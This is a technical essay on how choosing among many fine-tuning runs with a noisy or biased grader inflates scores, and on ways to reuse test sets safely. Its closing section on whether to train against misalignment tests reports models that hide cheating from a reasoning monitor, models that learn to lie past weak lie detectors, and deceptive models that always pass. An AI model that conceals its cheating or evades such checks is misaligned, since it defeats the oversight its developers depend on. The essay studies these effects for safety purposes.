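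Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that noise in the selection score can make the choice itself worse. They tuned a simple classifier on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. On average, the selection score kept improving throughout tuning, but the error on new data fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. They also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The more flexible version, which has a separate setting for every input feature, had a better selection score on 11 of them but a worse test error on 10. On the "heart" dataset, its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version.

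In the bell-curve model, by contrast, a larger sweep never lowers the winner's expected quality. The difference is that Cawley and Talbot's tuning used the score at each step to choose the next settings, so it could keep moving towards settings that only suited quirks of the 64 examples. A sweep planned in advance doesn't have this feedback. They also conclude that, for choosing a model, a score with low variance matters at least as much as one that is right on average. This does apply to sweeps, since a score that is wrong by the same amount for every candidate still ranks them correctly.

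### Bias that favours worse runs

The reassuring result depends on quality and bias being independent, and they may well not be. If a safety judge rewards every kind of refusal, the runs that refuse the most will get the largest undeserved bonus, and they may also be the least helpful.

If the correlation between quality and bias is r, the covariance of quality and score becomes q² + r·q·b, and the winner's expected gain in true quality is

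m × (q² + r·q·b)/s, where s² = q² + b² + e² + 2r·q·b

With the original standard deviations and a correlation r of −0.5, the true gain from 64 runs falls from 3.1 points to 2.1. The gain becomes negative when r is below −q/b, which is possible only if bias varies more than quality does. Suppose the standard deviation of the bias is 4 points and r is −0.8. The grader then scores the winner of 64 runs 6.7 points above average, but its true quality is about 2 points below that of the average run, so releasing a run at random would be better. With 512 runs, the winner is about 2.5 points worse than the average run.

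A developer is most likely to encounter this when the runs are all about equally good but differ in style. The differences in their scores then come mostly from the grader's bias toward certain styles.

### Errors that are larger for some runs

Selection can also fail even when the grader's scores are right on average for runs of every quality. Suppose nine runs in ten are ordinary and the tenth is erratic, with a true quality 5 points lower. The grader's errors average zero for both groups, but their standard deviation is 2 points for ordinary runs and 6 for erratic ones.

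In a sweep with 58 ordinary runs and 6 erratic ones, the top-scoring ordinary run averages 4.6 points above the ordinary level of quality, and the top-scoring erratic run averages 2.6 above it. With 900 ordinary runs and 100 erratic ones, these averages rise to 6.4 and 10.0. The winner is therefore usually an ordinary run in the small sweep and an erratic run in the large one. Score and quality still have a correlation of about 0.5 across all runs.

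Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whether or Where?*. Suppose quality has an upper and a lower limit, and the grader's errors are normally distributed with a spread that depends on quality. As n grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the level where the errors are most spread out. If that level is below average, the winner of a large enough sweep is worse on average than a run picked at random. Gui and colleagues study choosing among answers to one prompt, but the proof treats the answers only as independent candidates with a score and a true value, so it also applies to runs drawn independently from one distribution. In one of their simulations, heavier selection lowered quality even though the grader's rank accuracy was 83%.

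*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an essay by Thomas and Kwa, states that if quality and error are independent, selecting on their sum never does worse on average than a random pick. Without independence there is no such guarantee, even if the evaluator is unbiased.

### Heavy-tailed grader bias

Independence prevents selection from doing harm, but it doesn't ensure any benefit. That depends on how often very large errors occur.

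*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why. Under a bell curve, values become rare increasingly quickly as they get further from the average. Of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are also at least 5 above it. A very high score is therefore most likely to combine fairly high quality with a fairly large error. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare so slowly that one enormous error is more likely than moderately high quality and a moderately large error together. If error has the heavier tail, almost all of the very highest scores come from runs of ordinary quality with huge errors.

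Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this under three main conditions:

- Quality and error are independent.
- The error is subexponential, which roughly means that its tail is heavier than any exponential curve. Log-normal and power-law distributions are examples.
- Quality has a finite average, and its upper tail is lighter than that of the error by more than a factor of t, where t is the score threshold.

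As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the runs above it returns to the average of all runs. Conversely, if the error is independent, its tail falls faster than any exponential (as a bell curve's does), and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

Both theorems are about a random candidate from above a threshold, but they extend to best-of-n. The winner's quantile u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which increases with u, so picking the best of n is equivalent to choosing a threshold at random and then taking a random run from above it. As n grows, the threshold almost always lies near the top, so the limits are the same.

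Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results directly for best-of-n when quality has an upper limit. As the sweep grows, the winner's quality approaches the best possible if the errors follow a bell curve. If the tails of the errors fall exactly exponentially, it levels off between the average and the best. With power-law or log-normal errors, it eventually returns to the average. In that last case, if selection helped at first, there is a best sweep size, and adding runs beyond it makes the outcome worse.

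This decline doesn't show in the score, which rises quickly with heavy tails. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) calculates how much authors can raise a proxy score by trying K changes and keeping the best. If the gains follow a power law with exponent α, the typical best gain grows as K^(1/α). With α = 3, trying 512 changes instead of 64 doubles the typical best gain, compared with a 30% increase under a bell curve.

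In the power-law case, a grader would need to be almost perfect for selecting a small top fraction to be safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide that selecting a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. In the bell-curve example, picking the best of 64 still achieves two-thirds of the improvement a perfect grader would, even though the correlation is only 0.67.

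A score between 0 and 100 can't have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic limit. But a rare, large error can have a similar effect in sweeps of realistic size. Suppose that in the three-part example one run in 200 also has a quirk, unrelated to quality, that adds 30 points to its score. The expected true gain is about 2.4 points with 32 runs, 2.3 with 64 and 1.1 with 512, because larger sweeps are more likely to contain a run with the quirk. In much larger sweeps, the gain would start to rise again because the winner would be picked from among many runs with the quirk.

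Measurement noise is unlikely to have heavy tails, because it is an average over hundreds of items, and such averages tend towards a bell curve unless a few items dominate. Averaging doesn't guarantee the same for grader bias, because the same habit in a run's answers can mislead the grader on every item. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models, which are graders trained to predict human preferences, and found that the scores of 16,000 chatbot-generated texts looked roughly bell-shaped. That suggests light-tailed errors for individual texts, but it isn't evidence about whole runs. They also note that other researchers have seen reward models fail under heavy selection, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They favor the explanation that the errors depend on quality. If so, dependence may be a bigger danger than heavy tails.

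### Bias that survives a fresh sample

A common remedy for the winner's curse is sample splitting, which means choosing with one part of the data and evaluating with another. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this can fail completely when a predictive model does the evaluating.

In the simplest example, the outcome of a treatment rises steadily with the dose up to some point, then drops to zero at the maximum dose. An analyst fits a straight line to the data. Suppose the best outcome is 100 and occurs at 99% of the maximum dose. The line fits well, with a root-mean-square error of less than 6 points, but it predicts 99.5 at the maximum dose, where the true outcome is 0. An analyst who picks the dose with the highest prediction therefore picks the maximum dose. Fitting a second line to new data doesn't help, because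 that line has the same slope and the same error.

The straight line is misspecified, meaning that no slope could make it match the truth. Bastani and colleagues prove that regularization, the standard practice of pulling a model's estimates towards simple values, can have the same effect even when the model could in principle match the truth. They also simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, in which no assignment could do better than chance. Model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60%.

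These results concern policies evaluated on past data rather than the choice among 64 finished models, but both cases can involve an evaluator whose errors recur when it is rebuilt from new data. This is true of a judge model if another judge, trained similarly on fresh examples, would also overrate long or apologetic answers. In the worked example, suppose a second judge's biases are the same size as the first's and correlate with them at 0.5. The winner's expected lead on new items would then be 4.7 points, which is closer than 6.2 to the true lead of 3.1 but still well above it.

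Bastani and colleagues note that sample splitting works when the evaluation is unbiased, for example when it averages real outcomes for a small number of options. For a developer, an unbiased evaluation would mean testing the runs on fresh items with trustworthy marks.

### What a developer can check

The conditions differ in how easily a developer can test them.

| Condition | Possible check |
|---|---|
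| Measurement noise is small | Count how often runs get different marks on the same items, or re-score them on new items |
| Score and quality have a positive correlation | Have people grade a random sample of runs |
| Errors are no larger for poor runs than for good ones | Use the same human grades, but with enough poor runs in the sample |
| Grader bias has light tails | Look at the top scores, though only errors common enough to appear in the sweep will be visible |
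| A second judge doesn't share the first one's bias | Compare both judges with human grades; agreement between the judges is not enough |

To check the tails of the error distribution, Gui and colleagues propose taking candidates known to be poor and plotting the logarithm of the fraction that score above each level. A curve that bends downwards suggests bell-like errors, a straight line suggests exponential ones, and a curve that flattens out suggests heavy tails. A winner far ahead of the other runs is another warning sign. In the bell-curve example, the best of 64 runs leads the second-best by only about 1 point on average, so a lead of 20 points would be worth checking, although it could also come from an exceptionally good run.

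If people grade all 64 runs, the developer can calculate the winner's average true quality for every smaller sweep and see whether it has already begun to fall as sweeps get larger. A plot of these averages can't rule out a decline in a much larger sweep, because a flaw too rare to appear in 64 runs may well appear in 1,000. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating such a curve to larger sweeps when it is still rising.

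A check that takes less work is to have people grade only the winner and ten randomly chosen runs on the same new items, without knowing which is which. This requires no assumption about tails or correlations, as long as people's errors don't favour the winner. In the worked example, the winner should lead by about 3.1 points. If human marks are as noisy as the judge's, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, small enough to distinguish a lead of 3.1 from one of 7.0. With 400 items per run, people would have to grade 4,400 answers.

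## Theory: how checkpoints, related runs and repeated rounds add up

The calculations so far have mostly treated a sweep as 64 independent runs with one score each. The developer in the running example also scores 8 checkpoints per run, tries similar recipes and repeats the process for five rounds. Extra checkpoints and similar runs add less selection pressure than the same number of independent runs would. Extra rounds can add much more, because their runs inherit traits from the previous round's winner.

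### Checkpoints from the same run

If all 512 candidates in a round were independent, the limit on the KL divergence would rise from 3.17 to 5.24 nats, and the expected top score would rise from 2.34 to 3.04 standard deviations above average. Because checkpoints from one run are similar, the true expected top score lies between those two values.

The KL limit hardly depends on how similar the checkpoints are. Picking the top candidate amounts to picking a run and then one of its 8 checkpoints. Because the runs are independent, the choice of run can shift the distribution by at most 3.17 nats. The choice of checkpoint adds at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total shift is the sum of the average shifts at each step, so it is at most 5.25 nats. Without assuming independence, the limit for 512 candidates would be ln 512, or 6.24 nats.

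Selection can make a rare flaw at most 64 times as likely if the flaw affects a whole run, such as a fault in one run's data. If the flaw comes and goes between checkpoints, selection can make it up to 512 times as likely.

The rise in the top score depends on c, the correlation between the scores of two checkpoints from the same run. Suppose each score is the sum of a part shared by all checkpoints in the run and a part specific to the checkpoint, and both parts are normally distributed. The table below gives the approximate expected top score of the 512 candidates. Its last column gives the effective number of candidates, which is the number of independent candidates that would have the same expected top score.

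| Correlation within a run (c) | Expected top score (standard deviations) | Effective number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.04 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 420 |
| 0.9 | 2.72 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 2.48 | 92 |
| 1 | 2.34 | 64 |

Chang and colleagues found a gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of the median run, which suggests a standard deviation within runs of about 1 point. If the standard deviation over all candidates is 3 points, as in the earlier example, c is about 0.9. The 512 candidates would then be equivalent to about 190 independent ones.

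Much of the extra score from including checkpoints may be noise. Take the earlier example, with standard deviations of 2 points for quality, 2 for grader bias and 1 for measurement noise, and suppose that checkpoints from one run differ only in their noise. Scoring all 512 checkpoints instead of the 64 final models raises the expected winning lead from 7.0 points to 8.2, but raises the winner's true quality by only about 0.1 points. The developer would do slightly better by ranking runs on the average score of their 8 checkpoints, which cancels some of the noise. Scoring checkpoints improves the winner's true quality more if quality changes during a run, for example if some runs peak before the end.

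### Runs that resemble one another

Scores can also be correlated between runs, because the runs start from the same model, share training data and answer the same test items. In the simplest case, every pair of runs has the same correlation ρ. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Multiple Testing Procedures for Correlated Normal* (2023) splits such scores into a shared part and an independent part. In units of one standard deviation,

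score of run i = √ρ × C + √(1−ρ) × Zᵢ

Here C is the same for every run, each run has its own Zᵢ, and all of these are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The two terms have variances ρ and 1−ρ, so their sum has variance 1. Two runs share only the C term, so their correlation is ρ.

C raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it has no effect on which run wins, and its average is zero. The winner's advantage comes only from the Z terms. If m is the expected maximum of n independent draws, then

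expected top score = √(1−ρ) × m

The effective number of candidates follows from this value as before. Where it falls between whole numbers, the table interpolates.

| Correlation (ρ) | √(1−ρ) | Expected top score of 64 | Effective number out of 64 | Effective number out of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.34 | 64 | 512 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 2.10 | 34 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.66 | 13 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

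For very large sweeps, the effective number is roughly n^(1−ρ). This formula uses the rough approximation m ≈ √(2 ln n), so for 64 runs with a correlation of 0.5 it gives 8 instead of 13.

The KL limit for 64 runs stays at 3.17 nats for any such correlation below 1, because the runs are independent once C is fixed. They differ less from one another, though, so the same shift in ranks changes the score less.

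Other formulas for an effective number can give very different answers, because they describe averages instead of maxima. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), on price experiments, compares two of them, N/(1+(N−1)ρ) and N/(1+(N−1)ρ²). For 64 runs with a correlation of 0.5, they give about 2 and 4. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that a set of correlated results can't provide more evidence than 1/ρ independent cases. With a correlation of 0.1, even 1,000 results count as about ten. That number is right for judging how reliable the average of the 1,000 results is. But when a developer picks the highest, the 1,000 candidates are worth about 570 independent ones, so a developer who used a formula for averages would badly underestimate the selection pressure.

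### Estimating the effective number from a score table

Suppose the 64 runs consist of 8 recipes with 8 seeds each. The developer can estimate the effective number in four steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the scores among the 8 seeds of each recipe, and average it over the recipes. Call the result W.
2. Calculate the variance of the 8 recipe averages and subtract W/8, which is the part that comes from the seeds. Call the result B.
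3. Divide B by B + W. This is the correlation between two runs with the same recipe.
4. Simulate many sweeps with that correlation, average their top scores, and find how many independent draws would give the same average.

The 64 runs are worth about 44 independent ones if the correlation within a recipe is 0.5, and about 18 if it is 0.9. With only 8 recipes, the estimate of B will be rough.

This method can't detect anything that all 64 runs have in common, because a shared factor moves every score together. But the shared factor does narrow the spread of scores within the sweep. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability* (2026) shows that if each score has a known variance of 1, the variance within a set of equally correlated scores averages 1−ρ, so subtracting the observed variance from 1 gives an estimate of ρ. A developer seldom knows the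 total variance, but doesn't need it to predict how far the winner will be above the sweep's own average, because a standard deviation calculated within the sweep already includes the factor √(1−ρ). Multiplying by that factor again would count the correlation twice.

Comparing runs' marks item by item gives the correlation in their measurement noise. If runs pass 80% of 400 items, the noise in one run's score has a standard deviation of 2 points. Runs share some of this noise because a set with too many hard items lowers every score. If two typical runs get different marks on 8% of the items, the correlation between their marks is 1 − 0.08/(2 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.75. The noise that affects the ranking is then 2 × √(1 − 0.75), or 1 point, the same figure that Hu and Tang's formula gives.

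Automated searches can produce many near-duplicates. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), language models searched for stock-trading strategies, with about 100 trials per search. One formula for the effective number of trials gave 10 to 32, and another gave 6 to 8. Neither formula comes from the expected maximum, so they may not measure selection pressure well, but they show how repetitive the searches were.

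Gençay also found that adding average candidates to a search can weaken such corrections. Suppose a developer accepts a winner only if its lead exceeds what luck would produce, estimated as m times the standard deviation of the scores so far. Adding an average candidate to N existing ones raises m by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N) but lowers the standard deviation by a larger fraction, about 1/(2N), so the threshold falls. With 64 runs and a standard deviation of 3 points, the threshold is 7.0 points. Adding 64 more runs that each score the average lowers it to about 5.5, although the developer has learned nothing new about the winner.

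In a replay of 12 recorded searches, 30 such candidates lowered the threshold every time. Setting a minimum standard deviation limited the fall, and a rule that the threshold could never drop prevented it. Gençay therefore calculates the threshold from the full number of trials, which is conservative but harder to manipulate. We would need to measure real fine-tuning runs to know whether they are as repetitive as these trading strategies.

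### One large sweep or five rounds

Adding candidates has less effect when they are correlated, but adding rounds has more effect because each round starts from the previous round's winner. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 320 runs, each producing one final model. The developer could train all 320 from the original model and pick once, or train 64, keep the winner, train 64 more from it, and continue for five rounds in total.

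With a single choice among 320 independent runs, the KL divergence is at most ln 320 − 319/320, or 4.77 nats. With five rounds of 64 runs, each choice can shift the distribution by up to 3.17 nats, given the earlier winners. By the chain rule, the distribution over the whole sequence of winners can shift by up to 5 × 3.17, or 15.9 nats, compared with training for five rounds and keeping a random run each time. By the data-processing inequality, the same limit applies to the last winner alone. Also scoring 8 checkpoints per run raises the limit to about 26 nats.

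The limit on how much more likely selection can make a rare property grows even faster. A single choice among 320 runs can make a property at most 320 times as likely. Five rounds of choosing among 64 runs can make a sequence of winners at most 64⁵, or about 1.07 billion, times as likely.

Suppose a serious flaw needs five separate changes to a model, in order, and each round of training has a 1 in 64 chance of making the next one. A model that goes through five rounds without selection has about a 1 in a billion chance of ending up with the complete flaw. If the developer trained 320 models separately through all five rounds and chose only at the end, the chance of picking one with the flaw would be at most 3 in 10 million.

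Now suppose the developer selects after every round, and the grader always gives the highest score to a run with the next change. Each run has a 1-in-64 chance of having that change, so the chance that at least one of 64 runs has it is 63.5%. If the next round's runs inherit it, the chance of getting all five changes is 0.635⁵, or about 10%, compared with about one in a billion for all five arising by chance in a single run. The same process could assemble a rare combination of good traits.

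A similar effect occurs when choosing among responses. Suppose a model's ordinary answers match the best of N from an original model. *BOND* (2024) notes that picking the best of N answers from this model is equivalent to picking the best of N² from the original, and that M rounds of best-of-N selection are equivalent to the best of N^M. This equivalence doesn't carry over exactly to selecting whole models, because a developer who keeps one winner starts the next round with that model rather than a distribution of winners. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing an answer block by block can achieve a similar balance of reward and KL divergence to choosing among complete answers, with about a tenth as many samples per choice.

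The worked example shows how the gains add up. Assume that the runs in each round are on average as good as the previous winner, inherit its full grader bias and vary as much as the first round's runs did. Assume also that the developer uses new test items each round. The expected results, in points above the average run of the first sweep, are:

| | One sweep of 320 | Five rounds of 64 |
|---|---|---|
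| Winning score | 8.7 | 32.0 |
| True quality | 3.9 | 15.6 |
| Grader bias | 3.9 | 15.6 |
| Measurement noise | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Five rounds produce a much better model than one sweep with the same number of runs, but the score overstates the model's quality by 16.4 points, compared with 4.8 for the single sweep. Noise doesn't build up across rounds, because each winner gets a fresh score on the new items and only the luck in the final winner's score remains. Bias builds up as fast as quality because both carry over to the next round.

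### What slows the accumulation

These assumptions are generous. One likely problem is that runs in later rounds will differ less from one another if the recipes keep producing the same changes. Suppose the standard deviations of quality and bias shrink by 30% each round while the noise stays the same. The total gain in quality is then 7.8 points instead of 15.6, and the fifth round contributes only about 0.4. The KL limit is still 15.9 nats, because it depends only on ranks.

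Retraining may also erase some of the previous winner's advantage. If each round keeps only half of it, in both quality and bias, the gain after five rounds is 6.1 points. More rounds would never raise the gain above 6.3, because near that level each round would lose about as much as it added. If retraining erased the whole advantage, the last winner would be no better than the winner of a single 64-run sweep, and the KL limit would fall back to 3.17 nats.

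Selecting for a trait doesn't always change it in living things either. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* describes an experiment with 5,285 fish in which selecting for larger and for smaller bodies changed body size in only one direction. Bias and quality could likewise differ in how well they survive retraining. If a habit such as apologizing survives better than a skill such as judging which requests are dangerous, the share of the winning score that reflects real quality will fall with every round.

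Noise also wastes part of each round's selection. If the score were nothing but noise, five rounds would amount to five random choices.

### Reusing the same test items

The noise stays small in the five-round example only because the items are new each time. If the developer uses the same 400 items in every round, a model that happens to do well on those items may pass that advantage on to later rounds. How bad this can get depends on whether the scores influence which candidates the developer tries next.

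Suppose first that the developer fixes all k candidates before drawing the N items. The chance that a given candidate's average mark differs by more than ε from its average over unlimited items is at most 2·exp(−2ε²N), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that any of them does is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(ln(40k)/(2N))

With 400 items, the margin is 9.9 points for 64 candidates and 12.0 points for 2,560, the total number of checkpoints in all five rounds. The margins are wide because they cover the worst case, but with k candidates and N items the error grows only as √(log k / N), so extra candidates add little error.

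The calculation fails if the developer designs later candidates in response to earlier scores, because those candidates are no longer independent of the items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that can make the error much worse. Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no test submits k random sets of answers, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. The kept sets do slightly better than chance on those questions, and the vote adds up their small advantages.

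With 400 questions and 320 random sets of answers, the best single set scores about 57% on average, while the majority vote scores about 69%. Both would get 50% on new questions. The error of such an attack grows as √(k/N), where k is the number of submissions and N is the number of questions, so four times as many submissions can double it.

A developer who averages the weights of high-scoring candidates, or combines their recipes, is doing something loosely similar, but weights don't combine like votes, and real searches aren't designed to exploit the test. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that years of reuse had caused little overfitting on popular image benchmarks, and propose that similarity between models is part of the reason. Among 66 image classifiers, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared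 with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

Similar models tend to get the same test items right and wrong, so testing another one adds less risk of a misleading score than testing a dissimilar one. Mania and colleagues calculated that this similarity quadruples the number of models that a test set of 50,000 images can reliably evaluate, if researchers choose the models in advance. They also found high similarity among models from a large hyperparameter search. Similarity probably helps in the same way with fine-tuned copies of one model, although a 400-item test can reliably evaluate far fewer models.

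### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout that limits what a search can learn from a test set. The developer has one set of items to use freely and a second, hidden set. For each candidate, the procedure works as follows:

1. It calculates the candidate's average score on both sets.
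2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 point plus some random noise, it returns the average from the open set. The developer learns only that the hidden set roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the average from the hidden set with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a dataset while revealing almost nothing about any single entry. Dwork and colleagues prove that all the answers are probably close to the candidates' true averages, even if the developer designs each candidate in response to earlier answers. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as the number of candidates that overfit the open set grows more slowly than the square of the number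 of hidden items.

In a test of Thresholdout on pure noise, the training and hidden sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label. An analyst selected 500 attributes that appeared to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. With an ordinary hidden set, the classifier seemed to be more than 63% accurate, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting.

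The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. With the constants in the theorem, guaranteeing accuracy to within 5 points for 320 candidates would take about 6 million hidden items, even with a budget of one. Better methods could reduce this number, within limits. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) explains that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any computationally efficient method for arbitrary data needs a number of items that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds of questions.

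### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoid that limit by solving an easier problem. Their procedure, the Ladder, reports only the best score so far instead of a score for every candidate. When a new candidate beats the previous best by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder returns the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. The developer can't tell a candidate that just missed from one that failed badly, so the majority-vote attack loses most of its information.

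The proof counts how many different series of answers a developer could receive. If the margin is 1 point, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, and every other answer is a repeat, so far fewer series are possible than with exact scores. Each series leads to a fixed set of candidates, so the ordinary calculation for candidates fixed in advance applies to all of them together. With a suitable margin, the error is at most proportional to (log(kN)/N)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than √(log k / N) in the worst case.

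The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 320 candidates and 400 items, the expression is about 31 percentage points before multiplying by an unspecified constant. In practice, Blum and Hardt recommend setting the margin to the standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the previous best. If the two get different marks on 8% of 400 items, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points.

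They tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality competition run by the website Kaggle, and the rankings hardly changed. The competition had little overfitting to begin with, so this shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already reliable. In a simulated majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error stayed small while the error of Kaggle's usual scoring grew quickly.

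The protection weakens if several searchers use the same test and share their results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant has M accounts, the Ladder needs about M times as many items for the same accuracy. A team of automated agents with separate leaderboards would have the same effect.

### Accounting for every possible search

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting idea to repeated rounds of selection. Its method, REUSE, gives the search no scores, only the identity of the promoted candidate, if there is one. With 64 candidates per round and a promotion in each of the first four rounds, there are 64⁴ possible histories before the fifth round. Each history leads to 64 new candidates, so there are 64⁵ possible comparisons, or about a billion. The same number limits how much selection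 can amplify rare properties. REUSE sets its standard of evidence high enough to account for all these comparisons.

In exchange, it guarantees with a chosen probability, such as 95%, that every promoted candidate would also beat its predecessor on unlimited items. In an experiment in which a language model repeatedly modified a small classifier, REUSE made no false promotions, while other methods had false promotion rates as high as 20.7%. Its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

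The drawback is that small improvements go undetected. If the old and new models get different marks on 8% of 400 items, the smallest detectable improvement under Sun and colleagues' approximate formula is about 6 points in the first round and 11 in the fifth. Detecting a 3-point improvement in the fifth round would take about 5,600 items.

A simpler option for a developer who can easily produce new items is to freeze each candidate before drawing the items that will test it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explains that the ordinary correction for multiple candidates is then valid. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly freeze a shortlist after a prompt-tuning search and evaluate it on separate items, repeatedly splitting those items into one part for choosing and another for measuring the result.

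### Why these methods don't correct grader bias

In all of these guarantees, the "true" score is the average mark the same grader would give on unlimited items. If a judge model gives apologetic answers 10 points too many, the true score includes those 10 points. The Ladder and Thresholdout would both report that score accurately, and REUSE could correctly certify five improvements in a row that all came from more frequent apologies. In the five-round example, perfect protection against overfitting would still leave the 15.6 points of grader bias.

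Thresholdout could help if the hidden set had human marks. Dwork and colleagues point out that the estimate it checks can come from any source, not only an open set of items. A developer could therefore use it to check the judge's average mark against the average human mark on the hidden items. Whenever the two differed by more than the threshold, Thresholdout would return a noisy version of the human average, until its budget ran out. The correction would come from the human marks, and Thresholdout would only let the developer reuse them for longer.

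## Theory: whether selecting with a grader is safer than training on it

A developer who has a test for misalignment can penalize failures during training, or use the test only after training and discard any model that fails. The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that using it only after training is much safer. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on which tests developers should train on, restates the argument but is more favorable to using some tests in training. In this argument, alignment is a yes-or-no property, and a run is aligned if the finished model really has the aims its developer intended.

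### Discarding the failures

Suppose that one training idea in ten produces an aligned model, and that the test is right 90% of the time on both aligned and misaligned models. On average, 1,000 runs would divide like this:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

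odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) = (1/9) × (0.9/0.1) = 1

The ratio of the two pass rates, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong a pass is as evidence.

A developer who discards each failure and tries another idea at random ends up with a random one of the 180 that pass, so the released model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of runs pass, finding one takes an average of 5.6 runs, with a 14% chance that the first ten all fail. The selection shifts the distribution by −ln 0.18, or 1.7 nats, which is about the same as the upper limit on the shift from picking the best of 14 runs.

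MacDermott's example also assumes that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. A penalty for failing could then move the 810 failing models just far enough to pass while leaving them misaligned. All 1,000 runs would pass but only 100 would be aligned, so passing would give the developer no evidence of alignment. MacDermott presents this outcome as likely but not proven, because nobody can be sure how a penalty changes training.

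MacDermott compares this to offering a large prize to a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker, but someone who puts the sentence on a poster beforehand will get people who looked up the translation.

Now suppose that ten of the 900 misaligned models are deceptive and always pass. Discarding the models that fail raises the share of deceptive models from 1% to 5.3%. Training on the test could in principle turn any of the failing models into a deceptive one.

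### When training on the test does better

The pessimistic figure of 10% assumes that the penalty never makes a misaligned run aligned. Let t be the fraction of the 810 failing misaligned runs that the penalty makes aligned, and suppose the rest only learn to pass. The share of aligned models is then 10% + 81% × t. Training on the test produces a higher share than discarding failures if t is above 49%.

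*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes experiments suggesting that t varies a great deal. In one, OpenAI penalized a model whenever a monitor read its written reasoning and found a plan to cheat on a programming task. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer made this obvious. The monitor couldn't see the model's actions, though, which probably made hiding the cheating easier than solving the tasks honestly.

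In an experiment by FAR, a safety research organization, models trained against a lie detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies ended up lying more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Keeping the model close to its honest starting point also helped. MacDermott's hypothetical test catches 90% of misaligned models, so by this standard training on it might work quite well. However, catching a lie in one answer is a much narrower task than recognizing a misaligned model.

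### Ideas that succeed or fail together

The 50% figure also holds only if the attempts are independent. One team's training ideas often come from the same few people and may differ only in a setting or two, so they could easily all work or all fail.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is easy and 20% of ideas work, and a 50% chance that it is hard and none do. On average, 10% of ideas still work, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass even if the problem is hard. The released model then has a 69% chance of being aligned if the problem is easy and no chance if it is hard, or 35% on average.

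The number of earlier failures is therefore evidence about the model that finally passes:

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 3% |

If the ideas were independent, every row would be 50%. In the extreme case, where either every idea works or none does, retrying doesn't help. MacDermott accepts that retrying helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but doubts that every idea would work even if alignment turned out to be easy.

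### Rare success and weak tests

The starting numbers may also be too optimistic. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 2 to 99, or about a 2% chance. MacDermott concedes that discarding failures would not help much in that case.

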